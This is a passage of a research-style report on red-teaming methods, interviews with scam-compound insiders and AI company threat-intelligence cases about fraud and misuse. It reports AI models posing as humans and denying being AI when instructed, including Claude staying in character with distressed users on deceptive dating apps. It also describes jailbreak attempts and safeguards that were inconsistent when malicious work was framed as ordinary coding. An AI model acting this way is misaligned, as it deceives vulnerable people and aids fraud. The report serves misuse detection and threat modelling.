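| Invented ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The experts raised the attack success rate more than the ordinary users did, but their prompts were generally less varied. Only the invented users clearly increased diversity over the baseline, and all four handwritten characters reduced it.

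The historical revisionist persona probably did best because it often moved requests into the past, for example by asking how people did something in the 1920s. This trick works on language models and doesn't require having studied history. RainbowPlus already had historical scenarios on its list of styles.

The diversity score is also easy to misread because it measures how few words the prompts share. Two requests for the same fake rental ad would score well if one came from a yoga instructor and the other from a retired sailor.

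A model playing a fraud investigator has no experience of closing accounts, or of learning a month later that it closed the wrong one. It can draw on what investigators have published, which may be quite useful to an engineer who has read none of it, but it can't supply the methods that companies kept secret. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas are far from capturing real expertise and can be fairly stereotypical.

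The follow-up study, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), repeated the experiment on six models. The revisionist again did best, raising the average attack success rate from a baseline of 0.153 to 0.257. The mother and the yoga instructor scored 0.143 and 0.133, slightly below the baseline, so their small advantage in the first study did not replicate. Invented users still produced the most varied prompts, with a score of 0.67 against a baseline of 0.59.

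The new study also involved 11 people who evaluate and red-team AI systems for a living. They spent about ten minutes rewriting harmful requests by hand, ten minutes using RainbowTeaming's risk categories and attack styles, and half an hour writing personas for the program to use. Ten wrote a persona based on themselves. Another persona was a spy who had posed as an English teacher in Moscow.

All 11 participants said the program had produced attacks they would not have thought of, even though they had written the personas. That suggests personas can help people who are stuck for ideas, but it doesn't show how much, because the participants used them last, after 20 minutes of practice, and for longer than the other methods. The spy persona was also based on the tester's own idea of a spy, which limited how realistic it could be.

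Participants were more reluctant to push toward harmful material when writing as "I" than when writing about an invented character. This matters to anyone who wants to ask investigators how they would commit a crime.

Automated methods may also outperform real experts at some tasks. The system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found vulnerabilities at 3.9 times the rate of human experts given the same number of queries. It searched six categories of threat, starting from a curated set of examples, a repetitive task that suits a program. Twelve of its 47 findings counted as new attack patterns. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), expert guidance amplified known weaknesses but did not reveal new ones, perhaps because the experts drew on the same fixed set of techniques as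 the random search.

In all these experiments, what counted as harm was largely settled before the attacks began, so the experts had little chance to do better by identifying new kinds of harm.

### A decisive experiment

Comparing published exercises will not fill the gap, because red teamers work from very different instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length and whether they gave examples. They then wrote 45 versions of the instructions and had the same AI attacker follow each one, producing 22,500 attacks in total.

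Changing only the wording of the instructions changed how often the attacks succeeded. Success rates were higher with instructions that included examples of harm and lower with those that included explicit definitions of harm. Attacks also succeeded more often when the risk was described in very general or very specific terms than when the description fell in between. Feffer and colleagues held expertise constant and used only language models as attackers, so we do not know whether people respond to instructions in the same way. But if only one of two teams gets examples, we cannot tell whether expertise or the examples caused a difference in their results.

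Suppose an AI company is about to release an assistant that can read a customer's email, write letters and make payments. A decisive experiment would give the assistant to four separate groups before anyone else used it: fraud investigators, machine-learning researchers, people who have done both jobs, and people who have done neither, such as accountants or teachers. The last group is included because a fresh perspective might be as useful as long experience in fraud.

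Everyone would work alone for four hours with the same documents, access and instructions. Participants would describe, step by step, how somebody could use the assistant to cause harm, including any steps outside it. The instructions should not mention fraud, because that would reveal the investigators' subject, or ask for clever prompts, because that would favor the researchers. They should ask what an offender would do rather than what the participant would do, because testers hesitated to use "I".

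The experiment would need a fair number of people. Suppose participants typically describe five workable pathways, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the company cares about a difference of 1.5 between the groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need this many people in each group:

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² ÷ 1.5² ≈ 44**

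Paying 44 investigators and 44 researchers $150 an hour for four hours would cost $52,800, about a fifth of the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement for a fraud analyst. Grading would cost extra, and recruiting 44 investigators might be harder than paying them.

An editor would rewrite every pathway in the same plain style, because words such as "mule" or "jailbreak" would reveal who wrote it. A panel with members from both professions would then decide which pathways would work, how much harm they could do, and which were duplicates. The panel should also count mistakes, because a group that lists 20 pathways, 15 of them impossible, creates extra work for the company.

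The attack success rate would be the wrong score, for the same reason as in the invoice fraud case. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines whether and when the rate can measure a system's safety even in ordinary red teaming.

In a second stage, everyone could receive the same five pathways and try to get the assistant to do its part in each, a skill that researchers are more likely to have. If the investigators do better in the first stage and the researchers in the second, the company can divide the work accordingly. The STAR study tested only something like the second stage.

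The company could wait a year after release and see which of the predicted pathways criminals had used. This is the most convincing test, but a sensible company will block the most dangerous pathways on the list, and those predictions will then look wrong because nobody succeeded. Keeping the list secret from the company would avoid this problem but leave customers exposed to the predicted crimes. It would be better to give the company the combined list without saying who made each prediction, and later count attempts as well as successful crimes.

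### How many pathways nobody found

Suppose the researchers in this experiment find 40 workable pathways, the investigators find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The company then knows of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 pathways, and it can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many both groups missed.

The researchers found 12 of the investigators' 30 pathways, or 40 percent. If they were equally good at finding all the others, their 40 pathways should be about 40 percent of the total, which makes the total 100:

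**40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100**

About 42 pathways would therefore be on neither list. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in programs, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

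The estimate is rough even when the method's assumptions hold. A common adjustment for small numbers gives 97 instead of 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 65 to 129. The estimate also depends heavily on which pathways the panel judges to be the same. One member may treat a false invoice sent by email and one sent by post as the same pathway, while another counts them separately. If the panel had matched 16 pathways instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 75, and with eight matches it would rise to 150.

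A more serious problem is that some pathways are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 200 pathways, of which 20 are obvious and 180 are obscure. The researchers think of 16 obvious ones and 24 obscure ones, and the investigators think of 12 and 18. On average, the lists would share about ten obvious pathways and two obscure ones. As before, the company would see lists of 40 and 30 with 12 pathways in common, and it would estimate a total of 100, half the true number. Because both groups miss most of the obscure pathways, the overlap makes their lists look more complete than they are.

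Specialization has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 100 pathways, 50 that depend on how the model works and 50 that depend on how criminals handle money. The researchers find 35 of the model pathways and five of the money pathways, while the investigators find five of the model pathways and 25 of the money pathways. The lists are as long as before, but they would share only about six pathways, so the estimate would be 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200, twice the true number.

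The experiment is meant to detect specialization, but a small overlap between the two groups' findings is ambiguous. It could mean that many pathways remain undiscovered, in which case the company should keep looking. It could also mean that the groups are good at different things and have together found most of the pathways, in which case the company should make sure it employs both kinds of people.

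The company could split each group at random and compare the halves, which would help show whether the investigators' and researchers' lists differ because of specialization or because many pathways remain to be found. If both halves of the investigators name mostly the same pathways, and those pathways rarely appear on either half of the researchers' lists, specialization is the likelier explanation. If even the two halves of the investigators name mostly different pathways, there are probably many more to find.

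Splitting the groups would also show whether the investigators added more than a second team of researchers would have. In the original example, the investigators contributed 18 pathways that the researchers had missed. If all 100 pathways were equally easy to find, a second team of researchers as good as the first would find 40, of which about 16 would already be on the list. That team would add about 24 pathways, six more than the investigators did.

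Two teams of researchers would probably overlap more than a team of researchers and a team of investigators, since researchers have similar training and read the same papers. If each team of researchers found 40 pathways and 30 were the same, the second team would add only ten. The investigators added 18, so they would be the better choice. The company should compare their contribution with what a second team of researchers would have added, not with zero.

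These calculations all leave out pathways that nobody in any group could have imagined. Adding groups from more professions would make such pathways rarer, but the company would learn how many remained only when people started to use them.

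## Evidence from people who worked in scam operations

Companies can learn about some misuse pathways from people who have taken part in them, often against their will. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run compounds where trafficked workers defraud strangers online. These workers know things that a fraud investigator may not, such as what their bosses told them to type and which chatbot they used, but they may know less about where the money went.

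For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people from scam compounds about a crime called romance baiting. They then built an AI system to do part of the workers' job and tested whether common safety filters would detect it.

### Hook, line and sinker

Romance baiting is an investment fraud that starts as a friendship or courtship. It is better known as "pig butchering", a term Gressel and colleagues avoid because it dehumanizes the victims. The researchers divide the fraud into three stages.

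In the first stage, the hook, a worker sends a stranger a message such as "Excuse me, is this Mary's number?" The worker apologizes for the mistake and keeps chatting. Within a few conversations, the worker has to find out the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies and investing experience. The team then decides whether to continue, and drops people who have little money or too many doubts.

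The conversation with a victim lasts for weeks or months. The worker asks about the victim's day, reminds them to eat lunch, and casually hints at being wealthy. One survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about it.

In the sinker, a senior member of the operation takes over the account and persuades the victim to invest in cryptocurrency on a fake trading site. The site shows large profits, and the victim can often withdraw a little money at first. The scammers then block later withdrawals with invented fees and frozen accounts. One trafficking victim's team leader told him that a copy of such a site, including its source code, cost a little over $200.

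### What the insiders described

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 held higher positions or provided services, and included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region. They accepted only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part.

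The researchers reconstructed one division of about 300 people in Myanmar to learn how the compounds split up the work. They used insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing figures that the division's personnel staff confirmed. About 87 percent of the staff, roughly 260 people, worked on the hook and the line. The other 13 percent ran the sinker, laundered the money, managed the technology and supervised everyone else.

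The paper's abstract presents the 87 percent as a share of scam labor in general, but evidence from one division isn't enough to establish that. The pattern is probably common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one group of workers to another. Much of the conversation also followed a script. A Malaysian survivor said that trainers supplied the dialogue, "so we just had to copy and paste", though he also had lessons in manipulating people's emotions.

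The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and 34 insiders answered them. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, 30 of them through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

At least three quarters of the workers described using language models to make a message sound more fluent or upper-class, to translate it, or to draft a reply from the victim's earlier messages. Just as many described using face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35 percent described more ambitious experiments, such as having a model write a different opening message for each stranger or help one worker hold many conversations at once.

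Nobody reported a scam that AI carried out from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. That may not last, since the price of using models has been falling.

### Seven days with two partners

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the work of the line stage. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp, without knowing that one was an AI. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. The researchers said the others left because they lacked time or interest.

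The AI partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. By default, a chatbot replies at once, writes too neatly and never starts a conversation, so the researchers added software that delayed replies, inserted small typing errors, summarized earlier days' conversations and sent a friendly message after a long silence. On the fourth day, the AI claimed to have a fever, which gave the volunteer a chance to feel sorry for it.

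The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training in the same tactics. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

At the end of the week, volunteers filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). The clearest differences were in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and feelings of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a separate measure of online trust, but these differences were less certain (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085).

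On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Forty-six percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human, or about ten people versus four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test. With so few people, whether it is significant depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, a standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03. If even one of them refused the AI, the p-value is at least 0.07.

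The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had been preparing to mention for two days, with a story about helping a friend improve it. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app.

The human partners may also have been weak competition for the AI. They chatted as part of their normal jobs, and volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. A real scammer has had months of practice and may be beaten for missing a target. The experiment shows that an AI could win more trust than briefly trained university staff, which is a much weaker claim than saying it could outperform the scammers in a compound.

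Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings, because the app was free and volunteers could delete it if they regretted installing it. The partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a volunteer could reasonably assume that a university backed the request. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not predict financial losses.

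In a compound, though, the worker who builds trust does not usually ask for the money either. A manager takes over the account, and the victim may never learn that someone else is now typing. An AI could therefore replace many workers without being able to complete the fraud.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since several volunteers had been suspicious during the week but talked themselves out of it. One had asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer. People may be able to tell an AI from a person once they have a reason to compare them, but scam victims aren't given one.

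### Why the filters found nothing

The researchers also tested three filters that developers use to screen messages. For ethical reasons they could not send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days. Three experts checked 40 percent of them for realism. The researchers ran the same kind of test on dialogues from two other scams, tax scams and those in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid, and on ordinary conversations.

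| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversations | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper reports a detection rate of zero for romance baiting because every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

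Two of the three filters would have failed with almost any scam, since OpenAI and Google designed them to catch abusive language. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but a reminder to eat lunch contains nothing for it to flag. As in the rental scam, each message is harmless by itself, and only the sender's purpose makes it part of a crime.

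Gressel and colleagues recommend checking whole conversations for warning signs such as intimacy that grows quickly, followed by talk of money. Their interviews suggest that this might be difficult for an AI company. A worker who pastes in single messages for translation shows the company only fragments, and by the time anyone mentions money, the manager has taken over and may not be using AI at all. A dating app or messaging service would see more of the relationship, but workers try to move victims to encrypted apps early.

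The test also left out other evidence a company can use, such as linked accounts and payment details. It shows that these filters miss romance baiting, but not that an AI company's investigators would miss it.

### What required an insider

Much of the study did not depend on insiders. Any researcher with an account could find out that a chatbot writes affectionate messages in good Spanish. Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that required no knowledge of compounds. They instructed three leading models to pose as human, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not identify themselves as AI in any of the 300 answers.

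Insiders were more useful for showing what kinds of help scammers wanted. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested romance scams in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). They asked models for criminal assistance over a series of prompts and found that the models gave limited help unless testers used advanced methods to get around safeguards. This is reassuring about people who don't know how to run a scam, but the compounds already have playbooks. Their workers lack fluent Arabic or Portuguese, which a chatbot will provide to anyone.

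A researcher probably could not have learned some of the other details from a model. These include the handover to a manager, the ban on Chinese chatbots, and the fact that forced labor was holding back automation. A fraud investigator might have worked out the handover from victims' chat logs, but probably not the staffing or the costs.

Insiders also led investigators to a kind of harm that a tester thinking only about scam victims would miss. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) began with interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. C4ADS, the Washington research nonprofit where Di Girolamo works, examined two sets of software that the scammers named. One product, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of employees' desktops and used AI to produce reports on their behavior. Its sellers marketed it as an ordinary tool for employers, but in a scam compound it could help guards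 control people who are trying to escape.

C4ADS downloaded some of the tools and read their source code to identify the AI models inside, so this evidence does not rely on anyone's memory. One translation product combined four services based on language models and covered more than 100 languages. If scammers reach a model through software like this, the AI company may see one translation business with many customers instead of hundreds of suspicious accounts.

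Computer security specialists worked on the romance-baiting study with Ling Li and Ivan Franceschini, who had already written about the economics of the compounds. No group of computer scientists attempted the same study alone, so we can't measure what Li and Franceschini added, but the security researchers would have had trouble finding 145 insiders without contacts like theirs.

### What criminals write to one another

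Researchers can also study offenders by reading their forum discussions. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums from the three years after ChatGPT's release. They analyzed the threads by computer and read about 3,200 of them closely.

They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had transformed cybercrime. Beginners gained little from it because ready-made hacking tools were already easy to get. People who could already program used chatbots to save time, often in their legitimate jobs. Advertisements for chatbots without safeguards attracted excited discussion, but hardly anyone described using such a chatbot successfully. After 2024, users complained that tricks for getting around the main companies' safeguards rarely worked for more than a week.

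Hughes and colleagues found more practical use of AI in spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. A few romance scammers complained that AI was hurting business because lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them. When the researchers extended the data to July 2026, they found that forum users had widely adopted Claude for programming, though mostly for the same generic tasks that legitimate businesses use it for.

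For one of their samples, Hughes and colleagues had a language model select threads about AI-assisted programming and hacking. Those threads alone gave a misleading picture, as random samples showed that other uses were far more common. They concluded that such a tool mostly finds "what you already know to ask for", which is a risk for threat modelers too.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked specifically at fraud. They gathered 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, and assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Only 1,102 of the posts and comments (0.3 percent) mentioned AI, and 62 percent of those were in a single hacking community.

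The communities devoted to committing bank fraud and laundering money mentioned AI eight times. They produced about 5 percent of all the posts and comments, so at the overall rate they would have mentioned it about 52 times. This fits the insiders' statements that senior people still handle the last stage of romance baiting themselves.

The interviews, in which all 34 insiders used ChatGPT every day, reached different people from the forum research, so the two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Forum users choose their own tools and write about whatever is new, clever or for sale, while compound workers use what the boss provides and have little reason to discuss it on Dread. Someone who uses a chatbot only for translation may not think it worth mentioning, and a search for words such as "ChatGPT" cannot detect use that nobody mentions. Hughes and colleagues add that open forums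 give little insight into closed and more professional groups.

Neither the forums nor the interviews can show how much fraud involves AI. A company might conclude that fraudsters barely use AI if it read only the forums, or that they all do if it relied only on the interviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime is limited.

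### Memory, coercion and consent

Survivors' accounts are more reliable on some subjects than on others. Someone who spent four months pasting messages into ChatGPT is unlikely to be wrong about which chatbot it was, but may misjudge how many people worked in the building. Some of their claims are hearsay, such as one survivor's statement that he or she had "heard from our supervisor" that AI made the scripts more convincing. Survivors may also not have seen the whole operation. One said of the final stage, "I do not know how they cheat the money".

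Documents can add to what former scam workers remember. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, smuggled out records and gave them to reporters for the Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). He remembered chatting with more than 100 people in a typical shift while posing as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. The records show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day. Both figures can be right if the records include many people who received an opening message and never answered.

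Survivors may face prosecution for the scams, so they have a reason to emphasize that they were coerced and to play down their skill. Managers and AI specialists may exaggerate how advanced their operation is. People in both groups have little reason to lie about using a chatbot for translation, but their motives could distort their accounts of who invented a new technique.

The people researchers can interview are also unusual because they got out, sometimes after their families paid a ransom (one paid $40,000). Researchers found most of them through charities or survivor networks. They cannot interview workers who died in the compounds, and those who are still inside or who stayed by choice are harder to reach. *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders* (2026) partly fills this gap with posts on the social network RedNote. Some users described prison-like compounds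 with cameras in the showers, while others mentioned casinos, karaoke and supermarkets. One contracted worker complained of spending all his earnings in the compound.

Selection also affects the figure of 34 out of 34 insiders. Even a random sample with this result would be compatible with about 8 percent of workers not using ChatGPT. The uncertainty is larger here because the researchers did not choose the insiders at random, and workers from the same compound would have followed the same orders.

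Gressel and colleagues took notes instead of making audio or video recordings, to protect the people they interviewed. Two of them separately classified the same set of interviews and largely agreed (a kappa score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They have not released the transcripts, which is the right decision for survivors' safety but means that outsiders cannot check their interpretations of the interviews.

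Workers can still be in danger after they get home. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan, described his time in a compound and said he had since faced stigma, money problems and threatening phone calls. His bosses had beaten workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. OpenAI, which has banned a network of scam accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, also acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that people conducting scams can themselves be victims.

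An AI company that wants to learn from survivors should therefore pay them, protect their identities and let them refuse any question. It should not ask them to play the scammer again in a red-teaming exercise. Survivors can instead tell an experienced interviewer what work the bosses assigned, which tools the bosses supplied and when someone else took over the account, and the company's own testers can use those details to play the scammer.

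## What AI companies find when they investigate misuse

Former scam workers can tell researchers which chatbot they used, but the company that runs it can read what they typed and see when they signed up, how they paid and which other accounts share their devices. AI companies publish a small part of this information in threat intelligence reports, which describe misuse that their investigators found and stopped. OpenAI has issued them since February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including fraud, hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons research.

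### From a signal to a ban

An investigation may begin when an automated filter flags a request, when an investigator searches for a known pattern, or when someone outside the company sends a tip. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its report through its own detection and investigations. Tips about the other two came from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner and from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own service. Meta has given OpenAI several leads, including one that led it to a "task scam" (OpenAI, 2025), in which victims must pay before they can collect wages they have supposedly earned.

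The next step is to find the operator's other accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, about 70 news websites looked like independent local newsrooms. On September 11, 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The sites also shared hosting, and investigators traced them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. The articles took different political sides in different countries. The network published at least 8,913 of them, but hardly any real readers responded.

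Companies need more evidence to name an account's operator than to ban the account. OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts whose active hours and interests resembled those of North Korean hackers, but said it could not independently confirm the connection. Anthropic often states how sure it is. It had high confidence in linking a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but only low confidence that the people recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than a state agency.

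Banning an account may not end the operation behind it. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on the customer's own computers and doesn't need Claude. Even a late ban hinders scammers who need the chatbot for their daily work, but it has much less effect on someone who has already built the software they wanted.

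Companies also share what they learn, because each sees a different part of an operation. An AI company may see people preparing a campaign, while a social media company sees the posts and the victims. OpenAI learned only from Anthropic's report that both companies had disrupted the same actor. OpenAI says its safety teams also use findings from investigations to improve their threat modeling, so a case can change what the company tests later.

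### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) divides a typical online scam into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, such as a text message offering work. The "zing" makes the target excited or frightened, and the "sting" takes their money or information. The stages resemble the hook, line and sinker of romance baiting, but they also fit much faster scams, such as a call from a fake police officer who demands a fine.

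OpenAI judged that most of the scammers it had disrupted were fitting AI into their existing methods. They mainly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. A scam center, probably in Myanmar, also used it to organize schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online scams.

One Cambodian operation invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen members were discussing investments. One member posed as an expert and the others as more or less confident investors. The scammers had written the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. They sent one invitation to an OpenAI investigator, who could then watch the scam from the victim's side. A fraud investigator who saw the translation request would probably wonder why one person was writing every member's messages,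 while a prompt tester might find nothing wrong with it.

These findings match what insiders told Gressel and colleagues. The agreement is useful because OpenAI read what scammers typed, while the interviewers relied on what workers remembered. But both looked largely at compounds in Southeast Asia, so their findings reveal much less about other fraudsters, such as someone committing invoice fraud alone in Manchester.

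OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. It said people checked possible scams millions of times a month, but it did not explain how it counted either kind of use.

The estimate depends heavily on what share of scammers' uses OpenAI recognizes. Suppose it counts three million scam checks and one million uses by scammers in a month. If it recognizes only a third of the scammers' uses, the true numbers are equal. Scam checks are probably easier to count, because someone who pastes in a text message and asks whether it is a scam makes their purpose clear. The ratio is also a poor measure of harm, since a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people.

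### OpenAI's 2026 cases

Scammers had automated more of their work by February 2026, when OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. An operation that OpenAI called "Date Bait" advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist spoke to the men who clicked, then sent them to Telegram, where human workers joined in. A "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

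OpenAI's main evidence about the damage was the scammers' own messages, which suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI also seems to have converted one sum incorrectly. It lists a demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it would be about $1,200.

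The February report has better outside evidence for "False Witness", an operation that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money, then asked for fees in advance. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated have issued public warnings. A list of fraud victims is valuable to the next scammer, but a threat model that ended when the first scammer got paid would leave this crime out.

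OpenAI concluded that how scammers and propagandists distributed their material probably mattered more than their use of AI to write it. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, largely because some accounts were more popular than others. A test of how persuasively ChatGPT writes would therefore miss much of what determined an operation's success.

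In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. The fraud investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. A company with separate teams for romance scams and investment scams might have mistaken the network for several smaller operations. Investigators also found signs of forced labor, including the network's records of workers' debts and fines and conversations that mentioned detention and attempts to escape.

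### The dating apps

Anthropic's main consumer fraud case is a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people. According to Anthropic, a studio in China used Claude to build the apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, investigators found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

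Users in the United States swiped through a feed with roughly three AI personas for every real person. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought refills with in-app coins. The real people were gig workers whom the studio paid to send messages, make video calls and follow users back on social media. They did what Claude could not, which helped convince users that the AI personas were real too. The gig workers often had to write little themselves, because another company's model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

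Claude handled nearly 170,000 messages a day. A person writing two messages a minute for ten hours would produce 1,200, so the studio would have needed about 140 people writing every day to match that volume. The deception was not new, and Anthropic says the studio used no novel method of misusing a model. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the 25,000 users spent, and some of them may have left after a message or two.

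Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app. Many people knowingly chat with AI characters and want them to stay in character. These users did not know they were chatting with an AI, but an investigator had to look at the apps and their advertising to find that out.

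Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests there were clues. The studio told the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. In a few exchanges, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude kept playing the character. Someone reading those exchanges would have had reason to worry, even without knowing about the coins or the other apps.

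Prompt testing could have answered some of the important questions:

| Question | Could prompt testing answer it? | Could an investigation answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will Claude pose as a human when told to? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it stay in character with a user in distress? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the users know they may be talking to an AI? | No | Yes, by checking the apps and their advertising |
| Do the users pay to keep talking? | No | Yes, by checking the apps |
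| Does one studio run more than 20 apps? | No | Yes, by linking the accounts |

The first question matters most, because the business depended on Claude posing as a human. Gressel and colleagues had found the same behavior in other tests by asking the models. If Claude had told anyone who sincerely asked that it was an AI, the apps would have been much harder to run. Honest companion apps would have lost little, since their users already know they are talking to an AI. But the studio might have switched to another company's model, and a tester would still have had to decide that posing as a human was worth reporting.

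A fraud investigator would probably have started with the victim's doubts. Someone who has chatted with a match for a week will want a video call, so the operator needs an answer ready. That reasoning leads to the gig workers, whom nobody would find by testing Claude. We don't know whether anyone at Anthropic had predicted such a scheme before April.

Anthropic banned the accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models the studio had used for other jobs. Each could see something that Anthropic could not, such as an app's payments or the pictures on its profiles.

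Another Anthropic case shows how a good score in prompt testing can mislead. An Iranian operator asked Claude for help with malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the work resembled ordinary web development. A red team that tried only the obvious requests would have recorded a 10 percent attack success rate and missed most of the help the operator received.

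### Copying a model through fake accounts

Some of the largest operations were attempts to copy Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to distill Claude.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

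These figures and the attribution to Alibaba come only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. There it said that other companies had confirmed some of its findings, but it mentions no such confirmation of its claims about Alibaba. Outsiders would need the account records to check the figures.

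Much of the work of catching such a campaign is ordinary account-fraud investigation. The operators need thousands of accounts, and Anthropic describes the use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen customer credentials to get them. PayPal's investigators would have recognized these methods in 2001. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts warrant investigation.

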